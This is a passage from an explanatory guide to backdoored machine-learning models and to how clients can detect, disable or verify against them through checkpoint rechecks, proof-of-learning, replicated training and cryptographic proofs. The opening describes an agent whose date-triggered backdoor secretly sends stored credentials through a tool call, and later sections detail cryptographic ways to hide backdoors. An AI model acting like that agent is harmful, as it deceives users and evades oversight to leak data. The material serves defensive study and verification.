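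The client can still check what an agent does. *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent with a backdoor triggered by a 2026 date in its instructions. When the date is present, the agent gives users the same answers as it would otherwise, but also calls a tool that sends out stored credentials. A person reading the answers would notice nothing, but the client's software can inspect the call before carrying it out, without needing the weights or the training data.

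Judging each tool call is difficult because the same action can be harmless in one task and harmful in another. Boisvert and colleagues placed two guardrails on running agents, and the tool-using agent's backdoor still worked every time. A fixed rule is more dependable against this attack. If the client's software blocks every address outside an approved list, the agent can't send data directly to the attacker's server, whatever the trigger is. The agent could still email the data through an approved account or delete records it can change, so the client should also limit its permissions to what its task requires.

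## Are there backdoors that no inspection can find?

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical detector can find certain backdoors, provided that some standard assumptions of cryptography hold. The detectors described so far all miss some backdoors too, but a better detector might find those.

In one example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on validation examples the company has never seen and finds that its accuracy is good. But the company has planted a backdoor that lets it turn any refusal into an approval by slightly changing the application, for instance in the last digits of the amount. The company can then secretly sell this service to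 applicants.

The stop-sign backdoor used the same sticker on every sign, so a client who found the sticker would have found the backdoor. In the bank's case, the change that triggers the backdoor can differ for each application, and only someone with a secret key can compute it.

### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms, called Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor replaces honest training and produces a model $\tilde{h}$ together with a secret key $k$. Activate uses the key to turn any input $x$ into an altered input $x'$:

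$$(\tilde{h}, k) \leftarrow \text{Backdoor}, \qquad x' = \text{Activate}(x; k)$$

The alteration must be small, so $\lVert x - x' \rVert \leq \gamma$ for some fixed limit $\gamma$. It must also reverse the answer, so $\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x)$, where 1 means approval and −1 means refusal.

Now suppose that an inspector has a test $T$ that examines a model and outputs 1 as an alarm. Let $h$ be a model from honest training. The backdoor is undetectable if the difference

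$$\left| \Pr[T(\tilde{h}) = 1] - \Pr[T(h) = 1] \right|$$

is negligible for every test that runs in a practical amount of time. An alarm is then almost exactly as likely for an honest model as for a backdoored one, so it tells the inspector nothing. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if this holds for every test that can only query the model. It is white-box undetectable if it also holds for tests that receive the full description, including every weight.

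An undetectable backdoor cannot noticeably lower accuracy, because an accuracy test would then reveal it. Whether a backdoor counts as undetectable depends on which honest training method the inspector uses for comparison, since a backdoored model might look just like models trained by one method but quite different from those trained by another.

### A backdoor that needs a signature

A backdoor can use a simple checksum that testers will almost certainly never match by chance, even though every input is close to one that matches. The trainer divides the input values into 128 groups and secretly picks "odd" or "even" for each group. The backdoor activates only if the number of positive values in each group is odd or even as picked. An input chosen without knowing these picks has a $2^{-128}$ chance of activating the backdoor, but the trainer can make any input activate it by flipping the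 sign of at most one value per group.

Anyone who reads the model's weights could find that pattern and use it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature, which earlier served to release training data to a secret accomplice. They divide the input into most of its content, $w$, a single bit, $y$, and enough low-order bits, $s$, to hold a signature. The backdoored model is

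$$\tilde{h}(w, y, s) = \begin{cases} (-1)^y & \text{if } s \text{ is a valid signature of } (w, y) \\ h(w, y, s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To get a loan approved, the trainer sets $y$ to 0, signs $w$ and $y$ with its private key, and writes the signature into $s$. The model contains only the public key.

Without the private key, no practical method can find a single input on which $\tilde{h}$ and $h$ differ, even with access to all the weights. An applicant who has bought an altered application can't work out how to alter another. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

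This backdoor is black-box undetectable and works with any classifier. A client who has the weights may still see that part of the network checks signatures, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the check. They show that a network about four layers deep can check signatures for some schemes, and they suggest that it might look fairly natural inside a larger network, but they don't prove it. A client who specified the size of every layer might also notice the extra units.

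The input must also be large enough to hold the signature. A common type of signature takes 512 bits, while the last three digits of a loan amount hold about ten. A short application form may therefore be too small for this backdoor, but a colour photograph with 3,072 values can easily hold the signature in the lowest bits of those values.

The result matters most to clients who can only query a hosted model. The provider can put the signature check in the program that receives the queries, so the same method works for a language model of any size.

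### Rigging only the random choices

Goldwasser and colleagues also built a white-box undetectable backdoor, for a training method called random Fourier features. The method draws the first layer at random and never changes it. Training only finds the weights $v_i$ that combine the first layer's $m$ outputs:

$$h(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\left( \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i \cos\big(2\pi (g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big) \right)$$

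Here sgn gives the sign of the sum. Each $g_i$ is a list of random numbers, one for each input value, drawn from a bell curve, and each $b_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1.

The dishonest trainer uses exactly the data and the algorithm that the client ordered. It interferes only with the random numbers. It first picks a secret key $k$, then draws each $g_i$ so that $g_i \cdot k$ is very close to half an odd number, such as 0.5 or −1.5. Adding $k$ to an input therefore shifts the angle in every cosine by an odd multiple of $\pi$, which reverses the cosine's sign:

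$$\cos\big(2\pi (g_i \cdot (x + k) + b_i)\big) \approx -\cos\big(2\pi (g_i \cdot x + b_i)\big)$$

Every term in the sum changes sign, and so does the answer.

An inspector can have the weights, the training data and even the random numbers, and still not find this backdoor. The rigged numbers look like draws from a bell curve in every direction except that of the key, which the inspector doesn't know. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that telling them apart from ordinary ones is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe that even quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently, and have based new encryption standards on that belief. A variant for networks with ordinary ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, depends instead on the assumption that nobody can efficiently find a hidden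 direction, involving only a few of the inputs, in which otherwise random data vary unusually strongly.

The result also limits what anyone can certify about a finished model. Suppose a training method produced models with no adversarial examples. If a trainer could plant an undetectable backdoor in one of them, the backdoored model would have an adversarial example for every input, and no practical inspection could distinguish it from a sound model.

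Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no detector can catch every backdoor in a classifier. This is a narrower claim than their conclusion that detecting backdoors is impossible. A scanner may still find traces of a backdoor that a trainer planted by mislabelling examples.

### Does the key give its owner an advantage?

The random-features backdoor is hard for the trainer to keep to itself. Anyone who has an original application and its altered version can subtract one from the other to get the key, then use it to alter any other application. The trainer's first customer could therefore start selling altered applications to others.

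A more serious criticism of the lattice-based version is that someone without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key allows. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report this in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with noticing it. An applicant with a copy of the model would therefore have no reason to pay the trainer.

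Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that the key needs a far smaller change than natural adversarial examples do. They put the natural change at about $\sqrt{n}$ for an input of $n$ values. But the result they cite shows only that most inputs lie within about that distance of an input with the opposite answer. It doesn't rule out much closer ones, so the two claims are compatible. The criticism doesn't affect the proof that the backdoor is undetectable, but it means that many people could manipulate the bank's model, not just the trainer.

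### A backdoor that unlimited computing power can barely detect

Bogdanov and colleagues call the key holder's advantage over everyone else the strength of a backdoor, and they designed one whose strength they could prove. It produces colliding pairs, which are two different inputs to which the model gives almost the same output. A pair $(x, x')$ is $\delta$-colliding for a model $M$ if

$$\lVert M(x') - M(x) \rVert \leq \delta$$

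The attacker gets the opposite of what the bank's trainer wanted, because a change that should affect the output has almost no effect. Suppose a company checks a newer copy of a stored photograph for tampering by comparing the network's outputs on the two. Someone who can make colliding pairs could alter the copy without being detected by this check.

In this construction, the key is a list $z$ of $n$ numbers, each 1 or −1, and the altered input is $x + z$. The strength is

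$$\text{bs}(M; z) = \frac{\text{smallest } \lVert M(x') - M(x) \rVert \text{ that an efficient attacker without } z \text{ can find}}{\text{largest } \lVert M(x + z) - M(x) \rVert \text{ over all inputs } x}$$

If this is above 1, the key holder's worst collision is better than anything others can find.

The trainer again rigs only a random first layer that later training does not change. This layer turns $n$ input values into $m$ outputs, where $m$ is much smaller than $n$. The trainer first picks a vector $z$. For an honestly drawn row $a_i$ of the layer, $a_i \cdot z$ is typically about $\sqrt{n}$ in size, but the trainer draws rows for which it is smaller by a factor of about $2^{n/m}$. Adding $z$ to an input then hardly changes what the first layer passes to the later layers.

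The backdoor is hard to detect because an honest layer probably has such a $z$ too. There are $2^n$ possible lists. Each row accepts a given list with probability about $2^{-n/m}$, so all $m$ rows accept it with probability about $2^{-n}$. By this rough count, an honest layer should have at least one suitable list. Nobody knows an efficient way to find such a list, but the trainer of a backdoored layer knows one from the start because it built the layer around that list.

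Bogdanov and colleagues proved two bounds:

$$\text{distance} = \tilde{O}\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\right), \qquad \text{strength} = \tilde{\Omega}\left(\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm} \cdot \beta}\right)$$

The distance is the largest difference any test can achieve, however long it runs, between how often it flags backdoored models and how often it flags honest ones. $\beta$ measures the distortion of the later layers, which is the ratio between the most and the least they can stretch the gap between two inputs. $\tilde{O}$ marks an upper bound and $\tilde{\Omega}$ a lower bound, both omitting constants and logarithmic factors.

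If $n$ = 10,000 and $m$ = 100, the distance is about 0.1 before logarithmic factors. A test that raised a false alarm for 5% of honestly trained models would then catch at most about 15% of backdoored ones. The strength is about $10^{27}/\beta$, which is very large if the later layers distort little. But one common type of unit, the leaky ReLU, multiplies negative numbers by 0.01 and so can multiply $\beta$ by 100 in every layer. At this ratio of $n$ to $m$, the guarantee then becomes useless after about 13 layers.

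A simple test does slightly better than guessing. The inspector adds up the squares of the first layer's weights. For an honest layer with 1,000,000 weights, the sum averages 1,000,000 and typically varies by about 1,400. For a backdoored layer, the average is about 100 lower. That difference is almost useless for judging a single model, but an inspector who compared a few thousand models from the same trainer might detect it.

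Only the strength, not the distance bound, depends on a cryptographic assumption, because a key gives no advantage if others can find it. The proof again assumes that lattice problems are hard.

### What the clothing experiment adds

Bogdanov and colleagues tested the idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing. They trained a network to turn each picture into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar items. A simple classifier using these lists was right about 89% of the time, compared with at most 84% for purely linear models. The restrictions on the network therefore didn't make it useless.

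They then altered a picture of an ankle boot with a scaled-up version of the key. The network's list for the altered picture was much closer to the original's than its list for another ankle boot was. With some settings, the distance between colliding pictures was smaller by several orders of magnitude.

This shows that the key works, but not that the backdoor is undetectable. The first layer turned 784 pixel values into 256 outputs, so $n/m$ was only about 3. At that ratio, the distance bound is about 0.57 even without its logarithmic factor, and the guaranteed strength is below 1. Bogdanov and colleagues left the actual distance for this network to future work.

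Bogdanov and colleagues also measured how hard it is to find a competing key for a single layer. With 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs, the planted key reduced the layer's output to less than $10^{-9}$, while keys found by the best of three search methods reduced it only to between 0.03 and 0.13. A standard statistical test found nothing unusual in the rows of a backdoored layer. But an honest layer of this size would almost certainly have no key as effective as the planted one, so an inspector with unlimited computing power could detect the difference. They think it plausible that no practical test can, but have not proved it.

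### Which models the proofs cover

The table compares what each construction requires.

| Construction | Who can't detect it | Assumption | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check (2022) | Anyone who can only query the model | One-way functions exist | Any classifier |
| Rigged cosine features (2022) | Anyone with the weights and limited computing power | Lattice problems are hard | One hidden layer, drawn at random |
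| Rigged ReLU features (2022) | The same | Hidden sparse directions are hard to find | One hidden layer, drawn at random |
| Obfuscated model (2024) | The same | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist | Models that the trainer obfuscates after training |
| Rigged compressing layer (2026) | Anyone with the weights, apart from a small advantage | None for hiding it; hard lattice problems for its strength | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer, limited distortion and discrete inputs |

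The conditions on the 2026 construction exclude most networks in use. Ordinary training changes every layer, including the first. The limit on distortion means that no later layer can output fewer values than it receives, because it would then map some different inputs to the same output. A classifier that ends with ten labels usually needs such a layer, which is why Bogdanov and colleagues built a network that outputs longer lists instead. The requirement for discrete inputs is easier to meet, since pixel values are whole numbers and text consists of tokens.

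None of the white-box proofs covers a language model trained in the usual way. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the theory to language models, but only by changing what the client accepts as an honest model. It assumes that an honest trainer trains the model by any method and then obfuscates it, which means rewriting it so that it gives the same answers but nobody can follow how it works.

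The required kind, indistinguishability obfuscation, guarantees that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs that are the same size and always produce the same outputs. Goldwasser and colleagues had considered it and judged that it would not by itself make a backdoor white-box undetectable. The 2024 construction avoids this problem by scrambling the model without a backdoor too, so scrambling no longer suggests that a model has one. Text also required a different backdoor design, because a sentence has no low-order digits where a small change can be hidden.

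Cryptographers have candidate methods for this kind of obfuscation, but Bogdanov and colleagues call constructions that use it "far from practical". A client could also refuse any obfuscated model, but a vendor might say that it obfuscates its models to protect trade secrets. A client who accepts that explanation loses most of the benefit of having the weights.

Bogdanov and colleagues cite two more practical constructions for image classifiers, both from 2026. One hides a backdoor in already trained classifiers and relies on the difficulty of finding sparse directions. The other survived several defences in its designers' experiments. Neither has a proof that holds against unlimited computing power, but both apply to models closer to those that clients buy.

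### Disabling a backdoor without finding it

A client might be able to stop a backdoor from working without knowing whether it exists. For the loan classifier, the bank could round every requested amount to the nearest hundred before passing it to the model. That would destroy any trigger hidden in the last two digits, but a trainer who expected the rounding could hide the trigger in another field, for example in the spelling of the address.

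Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a more general version of this defence. The client adds random noise $t$ to the input many times and averages the model's answers:

$$h_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[h(x + t)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise and the model's answers lie between −1 and 1. Two inputs that are close together then get similar averages, however the trainer built the model:

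$$\left| h_\sigma(x) - h_\sigma(x') \right| \leq \frac{e\sqrt{2}}{\sigma} \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

The noise setting $\sigma$ has to be about 38 times the size of the trainer's change to the input to keep a backdoor from moving the average by more than 0.1. Noise also makes the answers less accurate. Under some conditions on the data, the average error rises by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $L$ is the most that the correct answer can change when the input changes by one unit. With 10,000 input values and a backdoor that changes the input by one unit, this bound is below 0.1 only if $L$ is under about 1/77,000, and few real tasks are that smooth.

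That is a worst-case guarantee, and Goldwasser and colleagues cite experiments in which several ordinary networks tolerated noise well. The protection holds for any model, so a client can safely add the noise and then measure accuracy on its own clean data. By their formula, estimating the average to within 0.1 with 99% confidence takes about 1,000 runs of the model for each query.

The defence also requires the client to know roughly how large the trainer's change is. A trainer who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes, or store the signature with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy so the signature can be read despite the noise. Averaging does nothing about colliding pairs, since it only makes outputs more alike.

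Further training is not a reliable remedy either. In most natural designs it leaves the signature check unchanged, just as retraining on clean examples leaves a separate backdoor unit intact. Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to protect a whole network against further training. They run three copies and take the majority answer, so that changing any single weight has no effect on the answer and every gradient is zero. This uses units that output only 0 or 1, which ordinary networks don't have. A client would also probably notice that the network was three times the expected size and didn't respond to training. Whether their rigged random features can survive further training of the whole network is an open question.

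### Why the client must control the randomness

A trainer can plant the random-features backdoor while running exactly the ordered algorithm on the ordered data, by tampering only with the random choices. Proof of which algorithm and data the trainer used would therefore not rule out the backdoor. Any check of training has to cover the random choices as well.

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest three ways to do this. The client can supply the random numbers, the trainer can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them jointly, which is safe as long as at least one server is honest. For most clients, the easiest option is to supply the numbers by choosing both the training seed and the program that expands it into random numbers.

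If a network's first layer is frozen, the client can generate that layer itself with little computation. The clothing network's first layer has about 200,000 weights, which a laptop can generate in less than a second. The client sends the layer to the trainer and later compares it with the first layer of the delivered model. If they match, the trainer has no planted key for that layer, and finding one is as hard for the trainer as for anyone else. This blocks the rigged first layers of both 2022 and 2026, which no inspection could have found. It doesn't stop the trainer from tampering with the other layers.

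In ordinary training, every layer changes, so the client can't check the delivered weights by comparing them with the ones it sent. It needs evidence that the whole run started from its seed and used the seed for every random choice. That includes the order of the examples, since a trainer can plant a backdoor just by choosing that order. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that proving that the run followed the seed takes the trainer considerably more work than the training itself. Such a proof also works only when the client has specified the entire procedure, so it can't help a client that relies on the trainer's expertise to choose the method.

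## Can the client check that the training was done as ordered?

A client that has a training run's data, code, settings and random seed, along with the weights from some point in the run, can repeat the next step and compare the result with the weights the trainer reported. This lets the client check the run without understanding the finished model or guessing at triggers. However, repeating every step takes as much computing as the client wanted to outsource.

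### Commit first, check later

Before training starts, the client and the trainer fix the data, code, settings and seed. The client should reveal the seed last, so that the trainer can't adapt the code to it. During the run, the trainer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and anything else needed to continue training, and immediately sends the client a hash of each one. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and making a different file with the same hash is practically impossible. If the trainer later shows the client an altered checkpoint, its hash won't match the one sent during the run.

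After the run, the client randomly picks some of the intervals between checkpoints. For each interval, it obtains the starting checkpoint, repeats the training steps with the data and random numbers it specified, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The last checkpoint must match the delivered model. The client must keep its choice of intervals secret until it has all the checkpoint hashes, because a trainer who knew the choice could tamper with the other intervals.

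Such a record helps against the employee who deletes poisoned examples after the run. Repeating the affected steps with the cleaned data would not reproduce the recorded results, and the employee couldn't change hashes that the client already held.

If the client rechecks a share $c$ of the steps at random and the trainer altered $k$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

$$P = 1 - (1-c)^k$$

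If the client rechecks a random 10% of the training steps ($c$ = 10%), its chance of catching the trainer is 10% for one altered step, 65% for ten and 99% for 44. A trainer who stops a 10,000-step run after 8,000 steps has to invent the other 2,000, so it will almost certainly be caught. A trainer who edits the weights by hand just once has a 90% chance of going undetected. To have a 95% chance of catching a single altered step, the client has to recheck 95% of the run.

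When the client rechecks whole stretches, $k$ is the number of altered stretches. A hundred altered steps inside one stretch count as one altered stretch, so a careful attacker confines the tampering to as few stretches as possible. Shorter stretches make that harder, but the trainer has to store more checkpoints.

If the trainer rigged only the random seed and nobody had fixed that seed in advance, the client has no chance of detecting this, even by rechecking everything, because every step reproduces perfectly from the rigged random numbers.

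### Why honest runs don't match exactly

Two machines that both do the training as ordered can produce slightly different weights from the same data, code and seed. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs add many numbers in parallel, and different models of GPU group them differently. The differences are tiny after one step but can grow over a long run.

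Most checks therefore allow a tolerance. If $W'$ is the client's recomputed result and $W$ is the trainer's checkpoint, the client accepts when

$$d(W', W) \leq \delta$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two sets of weights. This leaves a dishonest trainer some room. Each recheck starts from the trainer's own checkpoint, so it doesn't correct anything that went wrong earlier. A trainer could make a change just under $\delta$ in every stretch, always in the same direction. Over 1,000 stretches, these changes could add up to far more than $\delta$, and the client would accept each one.

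Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, removed the differences instead. They trained at higher precision than the finished model needed and rounded the intermediate results, which made most small discrepancies disappear. When a number lay close to a rounding boundary, the trainer recorded which way it was rounded, and the checker rounded it the same way. They reproduced runs exactly on three kinds of Nvidia GPU, for an image network and a small version of the language model GPT-2. The method slows the arithmetic and requires storing a log of rounding decisions.

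### Proof-of-learning

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) turns checkpoints into a formal record of training, intended to settle disputes over who trained a model and to check work done on hired machines. The trainer logs the weights at intervals, the examples in each batch, signatures of those examples and the training settings. Training is otherwise unchanged.

In each pass through the data, the checker repeats only the stretches between checkpoints in which the weights changed most. If a pass takes 1,000 steps, the trainer saves a checkpoint every ten, and the checker repeats five stretches, it redoes 5% of the computation. Storage is a bigger burden. A model with 8 billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so the 100 checkpoints from one pass fill 1.6 terabytes.

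Jia and colleagues chose to recheck the stretches with the largest changes because honest training moves in small steps, while a forger's shortcuts tend to leave big jumps. This should catch someone who swaps in a different model halfway through. But because the choice is predictable, a trainer can avoid the rechecked stretches by keeping every alteration small, and the formula above then no longer applies. A client can close this gap by also rechecking some stretches picked at random.

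The check on the starting weights has a similar weakness. It tests whether the weights look as if they were drawn from the agreed distribution, and the rigged first layers that cryptographers designed would pass. A client who supplies the starting weights doesn't need this check.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record takes at least as much work as training the model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) describes ways to forge one cheaply, and concludes that nobody can prove such a scheme secure without understanding better how training behaves. Much depends on the tolerance, which the 2022 paper describes as a compromise:

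$$\varepsilon_{repr} < \delta \ll d_{ref}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{repr}$ is the error from repeating the same steps on another machine, and $d_{ref}$ is the distance between models from runs with different random choices. One rule of thumb in the 2021 paper sets $\delta$ to the average size of a few training updates. A trainer could then deviate by about the size of an ordinary update.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes ways to check which data the trainer used with less computation. A model briefly fits the examples it has just seen better than similar ones it hasn't. The checker can therefore measure the loss on the examples the trainer claims to have used between two checkpoints. If the loss on them fell no further than on other examples, the trainer probably left them out. This test requires running the model but not training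 it. The paper's procedures, which also require the trainer to commit to its random seed, caught the forgeries then known from work on proof-of-learning.

The loss test is better at exposing missing examples than extra ones. A trainer who uses all the ordered data and adds 250 poisoned documents still produces the expected drop in loss. To find the additions, the client has to repeat the training steps that used them.

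### Paying several trainers

A client without the hardware to recheck the training can hire other companies to do it. In *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025) split a training run into stretches of about 2,000 steps. One company trains the whole model and returns the weights after each stretch. For some stretches, the client also gives other companies the same starting weights and instructions.

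The client then measures the distance between each pair of returned models, that is, how differently the two behave. Honest trainers' models differ only by chance, so the distances between them are small and similar. A backdoored model is farther from the honest ones and, if the attackers work separately, from other backdoored models too. The client finds the tightest cluster of distances and uses a statistical test to decide whether the main trainer's distances belong to it.

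Comparing the weights directly didn't work well enough, because an attacker could lower the learning rate so that the weights barely moved, which made backdoored and honest models hard to tell apart. Zest, which compares how two models respond to partly masked versions of the same inputs, worked better. Attackers who knew the method, and even the inputs, still could not imitate an honest model closely enough to avoid detection.

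In the main experiments, eight of 16 simulated trainers planted backdoors, each in a different way. Over 15 rounds, the method classified 239 of 240 trainers correctly, or 99.6%. The paper's summary gives this as the share of malicious trainers identified, but in the detailed results the method caught all 120 malicious trainers and wrongly flagged one honest trainer.

The client has to weigh that accuracy against the cost. In a run with 45 stretches, replicating five of them at two other companies adds 22% to the computing bill. If a trainer tampered with just one stretch, there is only an 11% chance that it is among those five. The statistical test needs about six honest trainers to be reliable. With eight trainers in all, replicating five stretches adds 78% to the bill.

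Jia and colleagues also tried sending the same job five times to each of three companies. This worked when one company was dishonest, but it fails once dishonest copies are as common as honest ones. Colluding attackers cause the same problem. Companies that look independent may rent machines from the same supplier, so one intruder could reach several of them.

Most tests of the method used image classifiers, although it also gave correct results for five trainers that fine-tuned BERT to sort news articles. Zest works only for classification, and the researchers knew of no suitable measure for models that generate text. Each extra company also needs the training data, so a client worried about leaks may not want to send its dataset to seven more companies.

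If honest runs match exactly, the client can check the training by hiring two trainers, as long as one of them is honest. In refereed re-execution, both do the whole job and commit to hashes of their checkpoints. If their final hashes agree, the client accepts the model. Otherwise a referee compares the hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through the part where the runs first diverge, and so on. In a run of a million steps, about 20 comparisons find the first step on which the trainers disagree. The referee repeats that step to see who got it wrong.

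Repeating the whole training run and comparing the results catches even a single altered step, which spot checks usually miss, but the client pays for the training twice. The repeat must also match the original run exactly, because a harmless rounding difference would look like cheating.

Optimistic re-execution usually avoids a second training run. One trainer does the job, and the client accepts the result unless an auditor repeats the work and objects within an agreed time. If the auditor finds a mismatch, the auditor and the trainer can use the same search to locate the faulty step. But the client needs an auditor with enough hardware and a reason to check the work, and the auditor has to see the training data.

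### Giving each step to a different trainer

In *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026) assign each training step to one trainer chosen at random from a large group. Later steps by honest trainers tend to erase a backdoor, so an attacker has to keep renewing it without knowing when they will next be chosen.

In a simulation, 100 trainers, half of them malicious, worked on a small image classifier. Without audits, the backdoor worked on 99.5% of marked images, about as often as with a single malicious trainer. In one set of runs, the backdoor survived an estimated 27 honest steps in a row, so erasing it took 28. When half the trainers are malicious, the chance that any given 28 choices of trainer are all honest is about one in 270 million.

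The client audited 10% of steps and, whenever it caught a trainer cheating, cut that trainer's chance of selection by about a fifth. This reduced the backdoor's success rate to 7.2%, while ordinary accuracy stayed at 80%. The audits added about five seconds to a training run of just over three minutes. However, the auditor was simulated, and the researchers assumed that it would detect 90% of the malicious steps it checked.

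The defence also works only if the attacker does not know when training will end. Otherwise a malicious trainer could wait and plant the backdoor in the last few steps. Seddik and colleagues consider this assumption natural because the client controls the schedule. But the end may be hard to hide in practice, because many training recipes lower the learning rate towards the end, and every trainer has to know the learning rate to do its step.

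### Proving the training mathematically

With a zero-knowledge proof, the trainer can convince the client that a calculation is correct without revealing the private numbers in it or making the client repeat the work. The trainer therefore doesn't have to show its weights to an auditor. If the proof covers every step, altering even one would make it fail.

The obstacle is the amount of computation needed to make the proof. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026, a survey) explains that training is much harder to prove than the answer to a single query, because it takes a long time, involves random choices and builds each step on the one before. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the systems built so far. The first practical one, from 2023, handled a model with about 1,000 weights. ZKAudit, from 2024, needs 328 seconds per training step for an image network with 3.5 million weights.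 ZKAudit also lets an auditor ask questions later about the data and weights the trainer committed to.

In that comparison, the largest model whose training steps anyone has proved is an image network with 10.1 million weights. Kaizen, the system used to prove them, takes 882 seconds per step, so proving a run of 10,000 steps would take about 102 days. Checking a proof takes about an eighth of a second. VeriLoRA extends proofs to language models, but Jin and colleagues point out that it covers only LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

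Liang and colleagues' system handles models with billions of weights by proving how well the finished model scores, not how it was trained. The trainer commits to the weights before the client reveals its test examples. The trainer then runs the model on those examples and proves that the committed weights produce the reported score. The trainer therefore can't tune the model to the test or substitute a better one during testing.

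A proof takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it takes less than half a second. These times are sums of measurements of a model's separate operations on artificial inputs of up to 512 tokens, and don't come from complete proofs of real models. The proof covers a copy of the weights rounded to whole numbers, because exact proofs of ordinary computer arithmetic would take much more computation.

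Such a certificate would be useful to a client who never receives the weights, because it makes the acceptance test trustworthy. But a backdoored model can still pass that test, and Liang and colleagues warn against reading the certificate as a guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

### Checking a model the client can't see

AFTUNE, a system built by Jin and colleagues, checks the fine-tuning of proprietary models. The checks run on the trainer's own premises inside an enclave, a protected area of a processor that can prove to the client which program it is running. The client learns only whether each check succeeded, so the weights stay secret.

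Training a large model entirely inside an enclave would be impractical, since even a small image network took 31 times as long to train that way as normally. AFTUNE lets the trainer use its usual GPUs and divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers for a few steps. The trainer stores the values that pass between blocks and sends the client their hashes. After training, the client chooses some blocks, and the enclave recomputes them. Neighbouring blocks share their boundary values, so if every block is correct, the whole run is correct.

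AFTUNE's recording, with blocks of four layers and eight steps, added 17% to the training time of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight language model with 14 billion weights. The records took up 206 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a job with 100,000 examples would need about 10 terabytes. Rechecking is also slow. For Llama-3.1-8B, rechecking one block took 48 seconds, while the whole training run took 76 seconds with recording on. The trainer can recheck many blocks at once on separate processors, but checking all of them takes a lot of computation.

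The table shows the chance of detection that Jin and colleagues calculated for Llama-3.1-8B with the same block size and 2,048 training examples.

| What the trainer does | Blocks the client rechecks | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5%, at random | 87.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the data | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisons 10% of the data | 10%, only where data enters the model | 97.8% |
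| Changes 10% of the weights once | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

Skimping is easy to catch because it affects so many blocks. Poisoned data shows up only in the blocks that take in data, and an attacker can fit 10% of this dataset into two of them. Checking only blocks that take in data therefore works much better, though the job is harder than the 97.8% suggests. The 10% that is checked appears to be a share of all blocks. The model has 32 layers, so only one block in eight takes in data, and checking 10% of all blocks would cover about four fifths of those.

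A single change to the weights can fit into one block of the training run, and the client then has to recheck half the run for a 50% chance of finding it. A client that worries more about sabotage than about skipped work may have to recheck the whole run.

The enclave's arithmetic differs slightly from the GPUs', so AFTUNE needs a tolerance too. The AFTUNE paper tests whether an attacker could hide harmful changes within that tolerance. For training in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, a successful backdoor required weight changes far larger than the normal discrepancies. It is less clear that this margin holds against someone who adds a small, permitted error in block after block. When the same system checked a model's answers to queries, bfloat16 was so coarse that some harmful changes were no larger than normal errors. Using 32-bit numbers made the normal errors 1,000 to 10,000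 times smaller and restored the margin.

Of the methods here, AFTUNE best suits a client of a fine-tuning service. However, the service has to install it and store the records, so a client can't impose it on an unwilling trainer.

### When the order itself is unsafe

Every method that rechecks training steps compares the run with the client's instructions. If the client's dataset contains 250 documents poisoned to create a backdoor, an honest trainer will train that backdoor into the model, and the run will pass every recheck. The same goes for a loss function with a backdoor hidden in its code.

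A similar problem is that the base model could already contain data traps or a secret instruction. AFTUNE starts from a hash that the service publishes for its base model, but the hash shows only that the fine-tuning began with that model. Proof-of-learning also requires a record of the base model's training, and a record for any model that it came from. A client who uses a proprietary base model would need its maker to have kept these records and to let someone inspect them.

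These checks help least when the client relies on the trainer's expertise to plan the training. The client can then confirm only that the trainer followed its own plan, and a dishonest trainer could write a backdoor into that plan. The client can ask for the complete plan before training starts and pay an independent specialist to review it. If the trainer commits to that version, later rechecks can at least show that it followed the plan the specialist reviewed.

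## Can a model be trained without showing the trainer the data?

Rechecking a training run often means showing the data to another company. A client that worries about leaks can instead reduce what any outsider sees. The methods that add the least overhead still leave the trainer with some readable data. Methods that hide all of it slow training or require the client to trust someone else.

### Sending less

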